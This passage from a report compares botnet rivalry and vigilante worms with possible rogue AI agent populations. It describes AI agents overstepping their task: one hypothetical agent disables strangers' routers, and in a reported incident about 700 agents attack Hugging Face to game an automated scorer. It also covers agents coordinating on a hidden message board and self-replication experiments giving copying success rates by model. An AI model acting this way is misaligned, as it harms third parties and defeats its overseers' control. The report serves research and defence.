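| Masquerade, 2026 | No official US figure | On affected TP-Link hardware and firmware | Factory reset or settings page | Original route blocked, unless the owner reverses the change |

WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, gives the figure of one million for Emotet in *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). The Justice Department had earlier identified about 1.6 million addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected over nine months, including more than 45,000 in the United States. For Masquerade, iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number of routers in the thousands, but MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reports that officials did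 not give a number. The Justice Department did mention thousands of TP-Link routers, but those were routers worldwide whose passwords the Russians had stolen.

### What permission added

BrickerBot's author lacked several of the FBI's ways of limiting mistakes. The FBI could obtain the same models and test its commands on them. In the KV and PlugX operations, it sent its commands through the malware itself, so a device without the malware could not respond to them. BrickerBot attacked any device that accepted a factory password, infected or not. Outsiders can't fully check the claim that the American operations left normal functions unharmed, because it comes from the agencies that carried them out and the published KV application blacks out some of the technical steps.

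Owners of the affected American devices learned of the operations only afterwards. The FBI argued that an early announcement would give the hackers time to change the malware. In the PlugX case, the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* asks to delay notice until 11 January 2025, more than four months after the first warrant. The FBI emailed some owners directly and asked internet providers to notify others, but the Justice Department does not report how many owners these messages reached. With Emotet, the BKA recorded the addresses of infected computers so that providers could tell their customers, according to BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*. Unlike BrickerBot's victims, an owner who receives such a notice learns what happened and whom to contact.

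Repairs made with permission did not necessarily last. The FBI left the flaws in Exchange servers unpatched and did not look for other malware on them. The PlugX command cleaned the computer, but the affidavit does not list USB drives, through which this version of PlugX spreads, among the things it cleaned. Emotet was spreading again by November 2021. Masquerade did the most to block the original route in. iTnews's description of the routers as "patched" is misleading, though, because the Justice Department describes changes to settings and still advises owners to update the firmware.

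The KV botnet's operators tried to take their routers back almost immediately. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reports that they contacted 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December 2023, including 2,158 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all ProSAFE firewalls online. On several days, 630 of the devices contacted the server that supplied the malware, which Black Lotus Labs calls a reinfection rate of 20.69%. This is a poor measure of how often the FBI's repairs failed, because the devices were spread around the world, while the FBI had cleaned only American ones, and a device that contacted the server wasn't necessarily reinfected. The report's timeline also lists about 3,246 addresses for 9 December alone, more than its total for the whole period.

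By the end of January, Black Lotus Labs had found no new command servers and considered this part of the botnet inactive. Lumen had also blocked traffic to the botnet's servers, so the FBI was not solely responsible. In November, Cyber Daily's *Volt Typhoon resurrects KV botnet following FBI takedown* (2024) reported that Volt Typhoon had begun rebuilding the botnet. Restarting a router removed the FBI's protection, much as it removes Hajime's, and left the router vulnerable again because it was too old to receive updates.

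An operation in early 2024 came even closer to Hajime's method. Criminals had installed Moobot, a relative of Mirai, on Ubiquiti routers that still had factory passwords, and Russian military intelligence then used the botnet for spying. The Justice Department says the FBI used Moobot itself to delete the malicious files and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. Hajime also blocked remote management, but the FBI's change applied only to routers already infected, was designed to be reversible, and left no worm searching for more devices.

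A German bill would give police clearer powers of this kind. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a government proposal of 22 June, would let the federal police delete or change data on other people's systems without the owners' knowledge if the data was involved in an attack. They would have to undo their changes where this was technically possible and did not defeat the purpose. If the police could collect data from a private system while doing this, they would need a court order and could act only against an urgent danger, such as a threat to many people's devices. In an emergency, senior officers could issue the order themselves, but it would lapse after three days without a court's approval. The think tank interface warns that the police could cause unintended damage and that their tools could spread to others, which are also two of the main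 objections to vigilante worms.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Anyone with the necessary skill can act before a court does. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each estimates its value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic person's estimate is positive, even if most of the others are negative.

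Suppose ten people are able to release a worm that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. For that risk to fall to 10%, each person's chance of error would have to be about 1%.

This assumes that the ten make mistakes independently. In practice they might read the same reports about Mirai and make some of the same mistakes. If they always made the same ones, the risk would be only 10%, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

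Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who can act alone give weight to the judgment of others who could act but have not. Janit0r had reason to do so, because Gevers asked him to repair devices instead of destroying them, and Weaver and Ellis had long before rejected even protective worms.

The curse is less serious when others can reverse the action. If a vigilante wrongly closes a port until the next restart, the owner or provider can reopen it. They would have to replace a bricked router, though, and couldn't restore an emergency call that failed in the meantime. A vigilante therefore needs to be much surer before bricking a device than before closing a port.

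Stopping a worm that closes ports is harder than reversing the change it makes on each device. An owner can clear Hajime from a router by restarting it, but the worm may soon return, and only the holder of its signing key can tell all the bots to stop. Someone who releases a self-spreading program may be unable to undo a mistake that would be easy to fix on one router secured by hand.

### The cost of waiting

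Vigilantes can reply that waiting also harms people. The FBI had observed PlugX since at least 2012 but obtained its first warrant to delete it in August 2024. That gap overstates the FBI's delay in this case, because PlugX has many versions and the clean-up depended on French police gaining access to the right server. The Exchange operation was faster but still began more than five weeks after Microsoft's disclosure, whereas Hajime's author once needed only ten days.

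Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If a clean-up would do good and each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is again a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A majority vote works much better. If at least six of the ten must approve and their errors are independent, they would approve a harmful act only about once in 6,800 cases and reject a good one about once in 600. But the people who might release a worm rarely know one another, and any who know each other have good reason not to discuss releasing one.

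Other people's restraint may also be weak evidence about whether a worm like Hajime would do good. Many people who could have released one may have held back because they feared prison, and the authorities may never have considered the question. This is the best reply to the unilateralist's curse, and it has some force for insecure routers, which authorities and manufacturers have often left alone for years.

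The slowness of the authorities is a better argument for closing ports than for destroying devices. Someone who is impatient with them can still choose the action that does the least damage if they are wrong. They can also ask the internet provider to act, since it can often identify the customer and may have permission to change the router. Janit0r complained that providers ignored the problem for months, but that is a reason to give providers a legal duty to respond, not to cut off their customers.

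### If an AI agent acts unasked

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, which can run commands by itself to complete a task, to stop an attack on its website. The agent traces the traffic to thousands of home routers, logs in with their factory passwords and disables them. Nobody told it to disable the routers, but the result for their owners is the same as a BrickerBot attack.

An agent might do in minutes what took Janit0r months, which would leave little time for anyone to notice a mistake. It could be more careful than he was, for example by testing its commands on a copy of the router's software, but such a test cannot reveal that an alarm or a medical monitor depends on a particular router.

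Agents would also increase the number of actors who could make the decision. If 100 agents replaced the ten people in the earlier example, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. The risk would be almost the same as with the ten people, even though each agent was ten times as reliable.

However, copies of one AI model are unlikely to make mistakes independently. If ten copies each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 65% if their errors are independent, but only 10% if they always make the same mistake. The average number of wrong decisions is the same in both cases, but when the copies share a mistake, all ten act wrongly together. That is worse if every copy disables the same model of router. The attack on Windstream's customers shows how much harm disabling many routers at once can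 do.

Shared errors also make a vote among the copies useless as a safeguard. If ten people each wrongly approved a harmful act one time in ten, and their errors were independent, a majority would approve it about once in 6,800 cases, but ten copies with identical errors would still approve it once in ten. Agreement between different models would be better evidence, unless they had learned the same mistake from similar training data. A human reviewer who knows which devices the agent may touch would help more, because the reviewer can refuse without judging whether the action would do good.

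It is unclear who would be liable. The British offences require a person who knows that the access or act is unauthorised, and the American ones require a person who knowingly sends a harmful command or intentionally breaks in. The company in the example asked only for its website to be protected, and the agent's developer may never have heard of the routers. A prosecutor would have an easier case if the company had seen the agent enter other people's devices before and let it continue. Owners might sue for negligence instead, but they would have to discover that an agent had disabled their router and find out who was running it.

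The company could avoid much of this by giving the agent access only to the company's own machines and those whose owners have agreed. If the agent found insecure routers elsewhere, it could report their addresses to the internet provider. The attack might then last longer, and some providers would ignore the report, but the agent would not cut off anyone's connection by misjudging what a router was for.

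## What the record implies for rival AI agent populations

An *AI agent population* consists of many running copies of agents that can obtain hosts or computing power for themselves. An agent that copied itself onto machines it had broken into would need hosts, as malware does, and might find rival agents already there. An agent that disables strangers' routers to protect a customer does not need those routers as hosts, because it runs on a machine its company pays for.

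Mirai runs on a cheap camera, but a capable AI model needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Machines that can run one are therefore scarcer and more valuable than routers, and their owners are more likely to monitor them.

### Whether AI agents can copy themselves

Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent on one server to break into a second server, copy an AI model there and start it running. The second server had a single, easily exploited flaw. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

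| Model | Refused | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, while GPT-5, released seven months earlier, never succeeded. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves.

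The Claude models had little trouble breaking into targets. Opus 4 took control of every target but copied the model's files over in only 8 of 36 runs. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in copying and starting the model.

The copies could also make further copies. In a single demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In separate tests, copies of the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made a second-generation copy in 9% of runs and a third-generation copy in 6%, again excluding runs in which the model refused. At the third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in 6.

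A population grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, a copy would need to attack more than three suitable servers to do that. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days and produce about 80 new copies.

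This calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Air and colleagues gave the agent its target's address and left out the defences a real company would have. They think finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck. If so, a population could quickly take over the few servers available to it, and rival populations would meet early.

These tests measure what a model can do when told to, so they don't show whether it would try by itself. Air and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which over half the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, though these models already had access to a cluster of machines.

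### How seriously developers take the threat

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably be unable to shut down hidden groups of these agents. METR still gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and chose to focus on measuring general autonomy.

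OpenAI and Anthropic have also given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, where it can no longer delay a release. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the capabilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards. Air and colleagues published their results after both decisions. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months is a reason to reconsider those decisions, but the targets were easy, so it is weak evidence of how far an agent would get on the internet.

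An agent with money could rent computing power instead of breaking into insecure hosts. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. Populations that pay for their computing power would compete for income and accounts, so the botnet evidence would be less relevant to them.

### TuxBot, a botnet program written with AI help

Malware authors already use AI models. Unit 42 recovered the full source code of TuxBot v3 Evolution. Its developer had a language model write a significant part of the code, and the model's working notes are still in the comments, including remarks about what "the user" wants. About 60 files carry a warning that the code is only for education and authorised security research.

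Roughly 70% of TuxBot works. It can guess passwords and launch attacks, but its three main systems for exploiting software flaws all fail, each for a different reason. Unit 42 fixed several other faults with a few prompts to a language model and expects the developer can do the same. Six new samples appeared in April 2026.

According to Unit 42, the part of TuxBot that removes rivals works. It searches a device's memory for Mirai, Qbot, Vamp, Anime and dvrHelper, kills any it finds and occupies their ports so that they can't return. Mirai was already removing Qbot and .anime in 2016. The list includes none of the botnets that competed for Android TV boxes in 2026, although TuxBot, like them, enters devices through ADB. The removal code looks like code that botnet authors have long passed around, and the AI model may have added little to it.

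TuxBot is also a person's tool for attacking other people's malware, not an example of an AI agent deciding to remove another agent. Air and colleagues put no rival agents on their target servers, so their tests don't show this either. The argument that AI agents would fight over hosts therefore relies heavily on the comparison with botnets.

### Which botnet findings carry over

Botnet operators lock each other out even though two programs can run on one router. Two AI models may be physically unable to share a machine. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, and Air and colleagues ran it on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which leaves too little room for a second model of that size. Two agents that use the same model could share one running copy, because the software that runs it can answer requests from several users, but they would wait longer for answers. Agents are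 therefore most likely to need exclusive use of a GPU when they depend on the same one and need different models. Agents that use a model through a company's online service need only an ordinary computer and an account, so many of them could fit on one machine.

Mirai's variants targeted the same devices because their code was similar, and they removed one another because they belonged to different people. Copies of one AI model might likewise attack one another if they had different owners or conflicting goals. They would have trouble telling rivals from allies, because both could have identical model files. An agent would have to check something else, such as the other agent's instructions or a cryptographic signature.

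Botnet operators copied one another's passwords. Agents running the same AI model would start with the same knowledge and probably find many of the same flaws independently. Under competitive exclusion, rivals that can enter only the same hosts are unlikely to coexist for long. Populations built on different models might coexist more easily if each could find flaws the other missed. Both predictions assume that agents rely mainly on what their model already knows. An agent that discovered a new flaw and kept it secret would have hosts to itself, as AKUMA did because of its unusual passwords.

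Hosts passed to rivals after Rapper Bot's shutdown because they stayed online and insecure. A company has more reason to repair an expensive GPU server than most people have to repair a camera, so rivals should take over fewer hosts this way. But a neglected server could be worth more to the second agent than to the first, because if the removal left the model's files behind, the second agent could skip the step at which Opus 4 usually failed. If an agent instead runs through an account with an AI company, closing the account leaves rivals nothing to take over.

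A new way to break into devices enlarged the pool of hosts available to Mirai within days. The same could happen with AI agents if many suitable servers had the same flaw. The agents' pool can also grow when models get smaller, because more servers can then run them. This has no real counterpart among botnets. Qwen3.6-27B needs one GPU, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two, yet the smaller model copied itself more reliably. A larger pool wouldn't necessarily stop rival agents from fighting over hosts, since the TV box botnets removed one another despite having a very large pool of devices.

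### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test their hacking skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI.

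Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. Of the 533 agents active on their message board at the time, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

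The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, though one did so only after another pressed it to keep its promise. METR noticed no agents free-riding by working on their own problems and leaving the shared work to others.

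The conditions favoured cooperation, and criminal botnets share few of them. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and they shared a goal. An agent that passed on a discovery could still use it, and OpenAI supplied the computers, so no agent had to evict another to run. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

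Conflicts arose when agents needed control of the same thing. One agent found that someone had overwritten a shared set of files it had asked others to leave alone, and it suspected recklessness or malice. To prevent this, the agents named owners for shared files and let others object to changes. In one team, the owner stopped responding after a file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file, and the owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The system was less useful when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

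One agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By 13 July, at least 19 had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that the model may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. The evidence also covers only agents that found the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched.

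### When agents would share a host or fight over it

Suppose two agents are on one server, which is worth 1 to an agent that has it to itself. If they share it equally, each gets 0.5. If one attacks, the owner notices the disturbance and removes both with probability q. Otherwise, the attacker wins the whole server with probability w. The expected value of attacking is therefore (1 − q)·w, and attacking is better than sharing if this is more than 0.5.

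Evenly matched agents, with w = 0.5, should never attack if there is any risk of detection. But if whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time and the owner notices 20% of fights, a first strike is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is better than sharing. If both agents reason this way and are equally likely to strike first, each can expect only 0.4. They would do better with a truce, but only if each could trust the other to keep it.

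Most malware can't negotiate with a rival program it finds on a device, but AI agents could. Signatures helped agents in the Hugging Face incident prove who had sent a message, but a signature can't prove that the sender will keep an agreement.

In this example, better monitoring has the drawback of giving rival agents a reason to leave each other alone, because even a first strike would be worth less than sharing if owners noticed more than 37.5% of fights. Owners would benefit from finding and removing agents whether or not the agents were fighting.

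Agents with the same goal have no reason to fight over the server. Each values the other's work as much as its own, so sharing is worth 1 to both, and fighting only risks losing the server. Agents are most likely to fight when their goals differ and their models are too large to share the GPU, unless finding another server is easier than fighting.

A merger can be hard to tell from a takeover, as with Aisuru and Kimwolf. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another copy with the same task and more time left. A hostile agent could also keep a rival's model running but replace its instructions, and an outside observer would see the same model in use on the server before and after.

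### Whether rivalry would keep rogue populations small

Rivalry might help defenders by dividing hosts among many weak groups. The typical DDoS attack came from far fewer devices after the police operation of March 2026. A divided AI population might similarly be unable to gather enough computing power for one large project. Agents can't always combine their work as easily as bots combine their traffic, so division could weaken an AI population more than it weakens botnets.

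Rivals also expose one another. A man who took over other people's botnets published the Mirai code that Avast studied. AI agents might report a rival's servers to their owners, especially if they could not capture the servers themselves. Fights would also create extra traffic. When an agent with a different model takes over a server, it has to transfer its own weights there. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs defenders can look for, but add that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so many might go unnoticed.

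However, dividing hosts among rivals doesn't necessarily reduce the total number compromised. Most of the home devices compromised before March 2026 stayed compromised, and in the two-strain model, weaker rivals only take hosts from the strain that spreads best. Rivalry reduces the total only if it also makes hosts fail, leads owners to repair them, or closes them to all intruders.

Agents can attract attention even when they aren't competing. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's cooperating agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI erased the agents' message board on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day. By 8 July a new set of agents had built another board. As with insecure routers, removing the current occupants helped only briefly while the vulnerability remained.

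### Whether rivalry would favour the most aggressive agents

The opposite view is that the most dangerous agents would survive the competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. He argues that selection will favour systems that deceive and seek power. He is mainly concerned with companies and armies choosing among AI systems, but the argument could also apply to rogue agents competing for servers.

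Botnets provide some support. Jackskid's operator kept adding ways to remove rivals, and police pressure also led to new features. Davila and colleagues describe each upgrade in version 7 of Kimwolf, including a backup command server on the anonymous Tor network, as a direct response to the previous takedown.

But Kimwolf's developers made these changes deliberately. Selection among AI agents would need differences that copies inherit, and the copies in Air and colleagues' chain had the same weights and instructions as the original, differing mostly in details such as where files were stored. Selection would have little effect on such a population unless agents rewrote their instructions, retrained their models or met populations built on other models. An agent able to improve its own instructions could change much faster than by random variation, though it might also introduce faults, as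 TuxBot's developer did.

It is also unclear whether selection would favour aggression. BrickerBot destroyed the devices it reached, so it could not use them to spread. Hajime launched no known attacks and lasted for years, and residential proxies are worth more when nobody notices them. An agent that removes rivals but otherwise stays quiet may keep its hosts longer. Such an agent would be persistent and hard to find, but no more violent towards people.

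*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between programs in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells, and take turns executing instructions. Each is written to crash the others and keep running. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the experiment kept the versions that did best against the winners of earlier rounds.

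A warrior trained against only one opponent was usually a specialist. Kumar and colleagues trained one against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. When the opponents changed over many rounds, the new warriors became better at handling opponents they had never met. One of the best beat about 80% of the human-written warriors in a test set of 317.

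Warriors from 96 separate starting points also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. If rogue agents developed in a similar way, defenders might recognise them more easily by their behaviour than by the contents of their files.

Kumar and colleagues found that training warriors against a longer history of opponents made them less vulnerable to old tactics. When warriors trained against only the latest winner, three of them would often beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of such circles by 77%. A botnet author who prepares only for the newest rival could similarly lose to an older one.

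Core War supports the claim that competition can produce more capable fighters, but its scoring rewards aggression from the start. The surviving warriors divide the points at every step, so each one gains when another crashes. Even so, the most successful warriors tended to run many processes at once, which made them hard to kill completely. The nearest equivalent for an AI population would be spreading copies over many hosts.

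The game is also far simpler than a real network. Its warriors can't change their code in response to a message from an opponent, agree on a truce or rent another computer. Nobody owns the memory they fight over, and no defender removes the most disruptive ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve together instead of training each new warrior against fixed opponents. An experiment to test the two views of rivalry would also have to let programs share space without losing points, and include a defender that looks for those programs.
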